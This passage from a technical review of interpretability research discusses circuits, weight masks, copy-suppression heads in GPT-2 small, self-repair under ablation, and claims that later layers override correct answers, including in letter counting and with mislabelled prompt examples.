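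The components missing from the circuit had helped restrict methionine to the right place, although the circuit could do part of this itself. ESM2 encodes position in the angle by which it rotates the vectors that determine where its heads attend. When the researchers switched off this rotation in the isolated circuit, it predicted methionine at 100% of the later positions they tested. When they switched it off in the full model, the rate stayed at 0% because the components outside the circuit still gave higher scores to amino acids that fit the surrounding sequence.

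This resembles component C in the toy network of the first section. Testing the circuit and the full network on the rest of the protein shows what the components outside the circuit do. Testing only the first position of proteins that begin with methionine would suggest that most of the network makes the circuit perform worse.

### When searching for a mask teaches the task

In the cases so far, researchers chose among whole heads and MLP layers, or the connections between them. A search over individual weights is far more powerful and, as noted in the first section, can itself create the ability.

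The untrained network in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* became much better at recognising handwritten digits when the researchers trained the mask directly. They left the weights at their random starting values and used gradient descent only to choose which ones to keep. The resulting masks reached 95.3% accuracy on the digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, while random masks stayed at chance. The researchers then gave every random weight in a layer the same size and scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. With these changes, the best mask reached 98.0% on the digits, compared with 97.7% when they trained the same network's weights in the usual way.

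The paper explains this as "masking is training". Setting a weight to zero changes it, so a search that keeps the changes that reduce errors does what ordinary training does, but with fewer possible changes to choose from.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed that a random network can also contain an accurate subnetwork for a much harder task, recognising the objects in ImageNet photographs. They gave every weight of a large random network a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent without changing the weights. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as a standard network with 21.8 million weights, all trained normally. Training the whole large network normally gave a higher accuracy of 78.1%.

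Their explanation for why such subnetworks exist is that there are so many to choose from. Let q be the probability that one particular subnetwork happens to work well, and S the number of subnetworks. If the chances were independent, the probability that none works would be

(1 − q)^S

There are about 126 trillion ways to keep exactly 25 of 50 weights. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, we would expect about 126 to work, and the chance of finding none would be around e^−126. This argument is more of an intuition than a proof, because real subnetworks overlap and their chances are not independent. But real networks also have millions of weights, and so far more possible subnetworks. The experiments fit the argument too. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, roughly the range in which the number of possible subnetworks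 is greatest.

A mask that makes a network good at a task doesn't show that the network had already learned the task. This concern grows with the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to choose the mask. Nguyen and colleagues removed at most three of SmolLM3's 576 heads. There are about 32 million ways to do that, so choosing one amounts to about 25 yes-or-no decisions. That is far too little information to specify a method for doing arithmetic, so SmolLM3's ability must have been in its weights already. A mask over half a billion weights involves half a billion decisions, enough that choosing them could teach the model something new.

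In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used masks of this larger kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, aiming to unlock what the paper's subtitle calls "hidden capabilities". They froze the weights of the language model and of the projector, which passes image information to it, and trained masks for both. Most of their results use soft masks, which multiply each weight by a number between 0 and 1 and so can weaken a weight without deleting it.

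On GQA, a set of questions about images, the score of a model built on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 5.7 to 59.5, compared with 58.3 after ordinary further training of the weights. With three other language models, scores started between 1.0 and 2.6 and ended between 58.1 and 61.9.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method adapts a model without adding knowledge. Their masks can't make a weight larger or reverse its sign. But the masks were trained with the same kind of error signal as ordinary further training, which can teach a model new things, and they reached about the same score. Most of the skill was plausibly there beforehand, because the model had already learned a great deal about language, and a near-zero score may partly reflect not answering in the expected form. We can't tell from the scores how much the mask contributed. Finding out would require training the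 same kind of mask on a model with reset weights, as in the BERT comparison described in the first section.

The same question applies to "personality subnetworks", masks that make a language model answer in the manner of a particular personality. If researchers choose a mask using example answers, the choice carries information about those examples. Comparing the mask with masks chosen for a different personality, and with random masks that keep the same share of weights, would help show how much of the effect depends on the particular mask. A later section covers researchers' use of mask search to look for refusal circuits in chat models.

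### Omitted parts can cause real mistakes

The rest of a network may still do harm sometimes. The best evidence comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they are supposed to explain.

On the indirect object task, circuits isolated from GPT-2 small mostly don't reproduce the full model's errors. Researchers tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three others found by automated methods. Under mean ablation, these circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Only two answers were possible in this test, so whenever a circuit didn't reproduce an error, it gave the right answer.

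On one test set of 26,000 sentences, the full model gets 225 wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit gets 193 of those right and repeats the other 32 errors. Someone who tested only those 225 sentences would report that the circuit solves 86% of the problems the full model gets wrong. But the circuit also gets about 170 sentences wrong that the full model gets right, so its net gain is about 23 sentences, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

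Errors may also be fragile. A model often makes mistakes when its two best answers have nearly equal scores, and then almost any disturbance can change the outcome. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that had equally small score gaps. On some multiple-choice science questions, the circuits no longer reproduced right answers better than errors. One circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, matched 80.0% of the model's right answers overall but only 46.7% of those with small gaps, compared with 54.9% of the errors. On the indirect object task, however, the circuits still reproduced right answers better than errors with equally small gaps, so something other than fragility must be involved there.

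To find the missing cause, the researchers searched for heads to put back into Wang and colleagues' circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would make it repeat the model's errors without spoiling its right answers. They settled on 63 additions and tested the enlarged circuit on the 26,000 sentences, which they had not used in the search. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

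Two controls support this result. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Raising the wrong name's score by a fixed amount in every sentence reproduced 20.4%, with the same loss of right answers. The original additions also helped under resample ablation, raising the share of errors reproduced from 40.9% to 60.9%.

The researchers then traced how the restored heads led to the 137 additional errors. Many of the errors depended on the object that changes hands. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, some of the restored heads pick up information about "bone". This changes the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name, so they copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced this information with what the same heads would have picked up from "snack", the circuit gave the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases.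 In fewer cases, heads in the first layer altered the representation of the right name, which made later heads less likely to copy it.

This is interference in a fairly strict sense. GPT-2 small has components that find the right name, but other components disrupt them on these sentences. Taking account of the object may still help the model predict ordinary text, where what someone gives away is often a clue to who receives it, even if the clue sometimes misleads.

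The pattern is not universal. In a small model trained partly on code, a circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers, so it was not meaningfully better than the whole model. The detailed tracing also covers only one circuit in one old model. But researchers can use the same method to test a claim that the rest of a network causes mistakes, by putting the suspected parts back and checking whether the exact mistakes return.

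### Controls for a convincing claim

Before concluding that a subnetwork has an ability which the rest of the network suppresses, a researcher should run at least five comparisons:

- Random masks of the same size, with the same mix of components. In the error study, random additions reproduced up to 41.3% of the errors, so a result of 40% for the chosen ones would have meant very little.
- Held-out tasks. A mask found with one set of sums should also help with sums from a different source. The researcher should measure unrelated abilities too, to see what the improvement costs.
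- Negative cases, meaning inputs for which the answer that the subnetwork favours is wrong. Examples are equations without a logarithm and positions in the middle of a protein. The test set should also contain the full model's successes in their natural proportion.
- Several types of ablation. Zhang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits from a method called Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. The average was 1.486 under mean ablation, 1.002 under resample ablation, and 0.971 when they replaced the missing parts with constants fitted to match the full model. Only the first of these would suggest that the circuits outperform the model.
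- The same search on an untrained network. This comparison is essential for masks over millions of weights and much less important for a choice of three heads.

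## Attention heads that lower the score of a repeated word

The experiments so far mostly found components that hurt a task without showing what those components do the rest of the time. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for one attention head in GPT-2 small. It lowers the score of the right answer on the indirect object task but makes the model better at predicting ordinary text.

### Two heads that write against the right name

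Wang and colleagues were looking for the heads that produce the right name when they found two puzzling ones, 10.7 and 11.10. (Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer, counting both from zero.) These heads attend to the right name, as the name movers do, but they lower its score. When the researchers simulated these heads attending to a single name, that name was among the five tokens whose scores fell most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

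Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a search for harmful heads used only the paper's test sentences, it would pick out both.

### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences built for one task. They found that it has one main job, which they illustrate with "All's fair in love and":

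1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word will be one that is already in the text. Here they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" win.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023), a blog post about the work, reports that GPT-2 small continues with "love and love" without the head. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the score of a second "Adobe"; the next word in the text is "passwords".

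This mechanism is not specific to names. In the indirect object sentences, the head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it is already in the text. The head would do the same to a wrong prediction that was already in the text. In the indirect object sentences, the suppression reduces the right name's lead but is usually too weak to change the model's answer, so accuracy falls very little.

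The same behaviour explains why, in another task, some heads lower the score of a token that would continue a repeated sequence, such as "Obama" after a second "Barack". Among all the heads of GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranks first both on this measure and on suppressing the right name, though researchers had treated these as two separate kinds of head.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. Many of the exceptions are words like "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy just because they have appeared before.

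In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token in real text more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. Sometimes the head lowers the score of a closely related token even more. After "America's private prisons", for example, it attends to "prisons" and mainly lowers the score of "prison".

A second calculation tested which tokens the head attends to. The researchers gave the head the vector that represents a prediction of some token and compared how strongly it would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the researchers used the current word in place of the predicted one. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a head that only looked for copies of the current word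 might also pass the first test.

Both calculations use idealised inputs, so the researchers also tested the explanation on the running model. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. It could still use information from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, but it could only lower those tokens' own scores. They then measured how far this changed the model's output, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical:

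effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The share would be 77%, for example, if ablating the head gave a divergence of 0.0100 and reducing it to copy suppression alone gave 0.0023.

The 76.9% figure depends on how the effect is measured. It was 82% when measured by the net change in the model's loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change on each token. The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a sensible baseline for judging the 76.9% is higher than zero.

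In a stricter test, the head's attention could depend only on the part of the residual stream that directly encodes the predicted word, and the head kept only 25% of its effect. That rose to 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted a correction for each token. The head evidently also uses other information, which the researchers have not identified.

### Harmful on many examples, useful on average

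A language model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. McDougall and colleagues plot losses between roughly 3.03 and 3.045 for GPT-2 small with and without head 10.7. Removing the head therefore raises the loss by about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. The effect is small, but this is only one of the model's 144 heads. About half of the head's benefit comes from the 5% of predictions on which it matters most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met the researchers' three conditions for copy suppression.

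The head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, but it can still lower the average loss, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the copying components give a repeated word a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%, but the repeated word is right just half the time. The loss is 0.22 when the repeated word is right and 1.61 when it is wrong, or 0.92 on average. A suppressor that lowers the repeated word by 1.39 logits makes the two words equally likely, so the loss is always 0.69. The suppressor raises the loss by 0.47 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.92 in the other half.

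The answer in the indirect object task is always a name that has already appeared, so the suppressor looks harmful, much as component C did in the toy network when John gave the drink.

Many heads besides 10.7 also do harm. Almost all the heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small directly worsen more than a quarter of predictions. One of these heads and one head in the layer just before those three each worsen most predictions, but still help on average.

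### Removing the copier also removes the suppression

Copy suppression helps explain why removing all of GPT-2 small's name mover heads reduced the correct name's lead so little. Researchers call a network's compensation for removed components self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused it, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other layers compensate for an ablated one even in models trained without dropout.

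Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example of how this can happen. One component adds *x* to a word's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. With *x* = 2, the possible ablations have these results:

| | Copier adds | Suppressor adds | Total | Change from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +2.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 | |
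| Without the copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Without the suppressor | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Removing the copier leaves the suppressor with nothing to suppress, so the word's score falls by 0.6 logits instead of 2.0. A researcher who ran only that experiment would badly underestimate the copier's effect. Adding up the effects of the two single ablations would be even more misleading, because the total is a rise of 0.8 logits, while removing both components actually lowers the score by 0.6.

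McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on the indirect object task. They ablated the three main name movers and recorded the change in each later component's contribution to the right name's lead. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation because they lowered the right name's score less than before. In a separate test, they replaced the signal these two heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about unrelated names. The heads then attended about equally to the right and wrong names.

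Much of the remaining compensation comes from backup heads, eight of which Wang and colleagues had identified. Normally, a backup head attends less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Once the name movers are gone, it attends to the name more and copies it. The lost score therefore returns partly because suppression stops and partly because backup heads start copying.

Suppressors can also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the repeated word's score is still high at head 11.10, which then suppresses it more. Ablating one suppressor can therefore make total suppression look weaker than it is.

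### How self-repair misleads ablation experiments

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair is usually incomplete, and it varies a great deal from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshoots, and removing a head that had been raising the right token's score makes that score go up.

Part of the reason is the rescaling step just before a transformer computes its logits. This step, called LayerNorm in many models, divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything left in the stream gets larger. If nothing else responds to the removal:

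new logit = (old logit − head's contribution) × *S*/*S′*

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.2, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit to 14.8 × 1.02, or about 15.1, so the score rises even though the head's contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against taking the figure too precisely. The rescaling depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model mattered most, zero ablation shrank the stream every time, and resample ablation did so 90.66% of the time.

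The final rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token has the highest score. It could inflate a gain measured in logits, but it couldn't by itself have produced SmolLM3's gain in arithmetic accuracy under zero ablation.

### Ablating components together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find backups that single ablations miss. A perfectly inactive backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model, because removing either one changes nothing. The difference appears only after the components that the backup would replace are gone. For a set of main components *M* and another component *u*, they calculate

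growth = (size of *u*'s effect after removing *M*) − (size of *u*'s effect in the intact model)

where an effect is the shift in the model's logits from ablating *u*, with more weight on likely tokens. An irrelevant head scores about zero. So does a head that matters equally in both conditions. A backup gets a high score.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small's three main name movers. Removing these heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then ranked the other 141 heads by how much their effect grew, and used AUC to measure how well the ranking separated the known backups from the rest. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by growth scored 0.941. The best standard method that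 uses only the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758.

The result depends on removing the right heads. The score fell to 0.40 when other sets of three, chosen to do similar damage, were removed instead. Even with the right heads removed, the method's top eight included only four of the eight known backups, though that is far more than the one or none we would expect by chance.

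Still, the top eight accounted for much of the self-repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate, the right name's lead fell by another 0.90 logits. In a separate test, a circuit without backups and the full model differed by 0.47 logits in their response to losing the name movers. Adding the eight heads to the circuit reduced that difference to 0.24 logits, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50.

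The method has two limits for studying suppression. The researcher has to supply the main components at the start, and it ranks components higher if their effects grow, whereas a copy suppressor's effect shrinks when the copier is gone. In the table above, removing the suppressor changes the score by 1.4 with the copier present and by nothing without it, so a head like 10.7 should fall towards the bottom of the list. Researchers might find suppressors by looking there, but Gong and colleagues designed and tested the method for finding backups.

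### Copying develops before suppression

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies how the two behaviours develop, using saved copies of Pythia models from different points in training. On the indirect object task, these models get worse before they get better. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model scored the right name above the wrong one only 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Meanwhile, its predictions of ordinary text kept improving. All nine other training runs checked for this model also fell below chance.

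At that stage, a group of heads was copying the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's. Changing which name the heads read earlier in the sentence shifted their output towards the new name, which shows that they were copying.

The researchers then traced the head that does most to counter the wrong name in the fully trained model back through training. After 2,000 steps, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowered that name's score by only 0.03. After 3,000 steps, it gave the second mention 85% of its attention and lowered the score by 1.34. By the end of training, these figures had reached 93% and 6.22.

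To test whether this change mattered, Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The right name went from 0.75 logits behind the wrong one to 0.85 ahead. Across three sizes of Pythia, this replacement alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, so other components must account for the remainder. Removing the head from the fully trained 160-million-parameter model lowered the right name's lead by 2.66 logits, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time.

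In these models the suppressor lowers the wrong name's score, so it helps on the same task that head 10.7 interferes with. Dahiya and Blondin also chose heads by their effect on this one task, and those heads may not follow the model's predictions as 10.7 does. The order of development may be more general. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, information about the repeated name was already harmful when the later suppressors still had almost no effect.

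It is still unknown why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may have no use until the network can copy, or the order may come from the training text. Testing these explanations would require changing the text or interfering with copying during training, then seeing how suppression changes.

### Why such heads form, and whether larger models have them

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a model would develop a head like 10.7, and they don't settle on one.

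Lowering the score of a repeated word may reduce overconfidence. Once a prediction is nearly certain, raising its score further barely reduces the model's loss if the prediction is right, but increases the loss a lot if it is wrong. Consistent with this, head 10.7 spreads probability over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite. But the head could be suppressing repeated words for some other reason, with lower confidence as a side effect.

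The head may instead correct for early layers that repeat words too readily. Those layers may learn to do this because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether suppressors develop at the same time as copying. Dahiya and Blondin found that suppression developed soon after copying started to cause errors, which fits this idea fairly well, but their results cover only a few heads and one main task.

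The third possible reason applies only to models that, like GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. Sharing the matrix gives these models a built-in tendency to repeat the current word, which a suppressor could cancel. This can't be the only reason, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker.

There is less evidence about larger models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best passed the test of attending to predicted words were among the three that most strongly opposed the right name. *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports many heads in Llama models that tend to lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, but no other head that fits the account as well as head 10.7.

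In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher examined heads that help a model give a true answer when the text contains a false one. These heads seem to suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false statements, so strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. Their behaviour depended on the subject matter and was more specialised in larger models.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives a more recent example, from Gemma 3 12B. It compares questions with negated versions that have a different answer. One head lowers the original answer's score when the question is negated. Restoring what this head normally takes from the answer words made the original answer about 14% more probable. In one example, the head lowered "Red" and raised words related to black, but the model's new answer was "Blue", so another component had to supply it. The head's effect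 depends on both the negation and the answer words, and it is unclear how closely it resembles head 10.7. With 12 billion parameters, Gemma 3 12B is also small beside the leading models of late 2026, and it is unknown how much of their behaviour depends on heads of this kind.

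## Correct answers overridden in later layers

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a repeated word whether the word is right or wrong. Some researchers make the stronger claim that, on other tasks, a model computes the right answer in its earlier layers and the last layers then override it. If that happens often, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from probes and the logit lens, and neither is enough to establish it.

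### Counting letters in a word

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that language models do represent the letter count, but late components suppress it. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens rather than letters.

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters completed 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the model's most likely next token counted as its answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three counts, whatever the word. Versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

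Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from each layer. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that counted letters within single tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. Some of the information therefore never reaches that token, which is a different problem from suppression.

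The evidence for suppression itself comes mainly from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the right one widened in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP layer added about 7.5 percentage points to this gap and the final attention heads only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP layer added about 4 points, the final attention heads 9 and the final MLP layer 8.

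### What a probe can read

No word appeared in both the training and test sets for the probes, so they could not succeed by memorising words. A probe can still do well on new words by using shortcuts, although Datta and colleagues argued that separating the words made further controls unnecessary.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found several cues in their own counting task that predicted the answer without any counting. A letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common count. After they balanced the lengths, the number of repeated letters in the word still predicted the count 59% of the time. The identity of the letter being counted predicted it 46% of the time, partly because that letter was "e" in about half the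 words with three occurrences.

Across 16 models, probes on the original task beat such shortcuts in only two. Acharya and colleagues then redesigned the task to remove the shortcuts, and the probes beat whatever shortcuts remained in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. So most models encode something about the count, but raw probe accuracy greatly overstates how much. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so their probes could not use the letter's identity as a shortcut, but they could still use word length.

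On the redesigned tasks, the probes were 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. This comparison still favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of labelled words while the models were given three examples. About half of the probes' advantage over the shortcuts also remained when the prompt didn't ask for a count. The probes may therefore be reading a by-product of how the model represents words, rather than an answer it has computed.

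A model may also hold the count in a form that its output can't use. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Garcia in which the direction that encoded a count was nearly at right angles to the directions the final matrix uses to compute digit logits, so a strong internal signal for "three" adds almost nothing to the logit of "3". The model gets the answer wrong because it never converts the signal into a form the output can use, even if no later component suppresses it.

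### Does the final layer suppress the right answer?

Looking only at wrong answers can make a model appear to suppress right ones. Suppose Llama gives the three counts equal probability before its final layer, which then raises one of them at random to 40% and lowers the others to 30%. On a third of the prompts, the layer raises the right answer. On the rest, a wrong answer ends up 10 points ahead of the right one. A researcher who examined only those prompts would find that the final layer widened the gap by 10 points every time, even though it raised a count at random. Llama's answers were close to random, so this effect could account for much of the 7.5 points.

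Qwen's results may reflect a general preference for "1". A layer that raises "1" on every prompt widens the gap when the answer is 2 or 3, and helps when it is 1. A letter that appears in an ordinary word usually appears only once, so "1" is a sensible guess for a model that can't count. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether the final layer lowers "2" more than "3" on prompts whose answer is 2. If it lowers both equally, it isn't responding to the right count. Datta and colleagues don't report this comparison.

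A late change of answer in the logit lens can also be normal computation. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) studied 4,401 arithmetic problems that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B got right. In 63.6% of them, the result of the first step was the lens's top token at some layer. For 2 + 3 × 3, for example, the top token might be 9 at one layer and 11 at a later one. Late layers can also lower confidence in a right answer without changing it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that a 12-layer model predicts "Lincoln" after "Abraham" from its first layer on, and that the last MLP layer slightly reduces the model's confidence in that answer.

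Datta and colleagues don't report Llama's accuracy with the final MLP layer ablated, but their logit lens readings provide a partial substitute. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the logit lens amounts to zeroing every later layer, so reading Llama just before its final MLP layer gives the same scores as running it with that layer zeroed. On the prompts Llama got wrong, this would narrow the gap by about 7.5 points on average. These results don't show how many of those answers would become right, or how many right answers would become wrong, so it is unknown how much accuracy the ablation would restore.

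Activation patching adds a little causal evidence. When one Qwen head's output was copied from a run in which the model favoured the right answer into a second run, the scores moved away from that answer by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. No single head stood out as carrying letter information to the end of the prompt.

### Ablating the suspected layer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, ran the ablation on a related task. The prompt repeats the word "apple", separated by spaces, and asks how many times it appears. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Probes recover the count almost perfectly from nearly every layer. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that a late MLP layer overwrites it.

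The table shows the models' answers after he removed that layer's output, by zeroing it or by replacing it with its average over lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, zeroed | 3B, zeroed | 3B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

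In the smaller model, the ablation corrected no wrong answers and made the only right one wrong. In the larger model, both ablations moved the scores towards the right count at every length, but averaging produced the right answer for only three of the six lists. One of those three may be luck, because the intact 3B model answers 11 when given ten different words, and the inserted average may therefore push the answer towards 11.

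The logit lens also shows little sign that the model had a correct count before the late layer changed it. In the 1B model, the top-ranked number just before the suspect layer was 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. In the 3B model, it was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. The late layer seems mostly to replace one fixed guess with another. The probes may have detected something simpler than a count, such as prompt length, since each extra apple adds one token to the prompt.

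Changing the prompt's format worked better than ablation for Llama-3.2-3B. The model counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. This looks more like gating, because the model can produce the right answer when the prompt puts it in a different state. The same change did not help Llama-3.2-1B.

All these models are small and date from 2024. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B counted ten apples correctly and the 1.5B version did not, but Datta and colleagues saw no such improvement with size in counting letters. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading chatbots of November 2025 correctly answered the plain strawberry question, possibly because developers had trained them on it. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still gave wrong answers to slight variations, such as a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra R. These failures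 were hand-picked, so they do not give an error rate, and all three products have newer versions now. A chatbot can also spell out a word before it answers, which the one-token tests do not allow. The studies of small models therefore provide little evidence about the cause of any miscounts by current models.

### False examples in the prompt

An earlier experiment provides better evidence of overriding. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, followed by a new case. In some prompts, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way. For example, all positive texts might be labelled "negative".

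The score is based on how each label's probability compares with its own median over the dataset, so a constant preference for one label can't affect it. The letter-counting study lacks this control.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answers read from the first half of the network were similarly accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. From about layer 14, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall "overthinking". To find its source, they zeroed different components after layer 16. The accuracies below are averages over 14 datasets.

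| GPT-J | Wrong examples | Right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late MLP layers zeroed | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Late attention heads zeroed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| All late layers zeroed | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Zeroing the late attention heads recovered about 10 of the 28 points of accuracy lost when the examples were wrong, and lowered accuracy by about one point when they were right. Zeroing the late MLP layers had almost no effect, unlike in the counting studies. The result was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. Zeroing all of its late layers raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error.

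Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. They scored each head by its attention to those labels minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. They took the five highest-scoring heads on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, and named them false induction heads. On that dataset, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was almost exactly zero.

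Zeroing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average across the 14 other datasets. Zeroing five random heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the heads override an answer the model would otherwise give, because the researchers identified what the heads copy and removing them helped on tasks not used to choose them. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because other components contribute or because zeroing the heads disrupted the network and hid part of the benefit.

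*In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B that shows why the comparison with a control prompt is essential. With misleading labels, the logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11 and 0% of the time by layer 14. In the control condition, the rate also fell, but to 49%. About half of the apparent overriding was therefore not caused by the misleading labels.

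### The cost of removing heads that follow examples

When the examples in a prompt contradict what a model learned in training, following them is a mistake only if the person writing the prompt didn't intend it. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma 2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 examples, the model continued the pattern 86% of the time.

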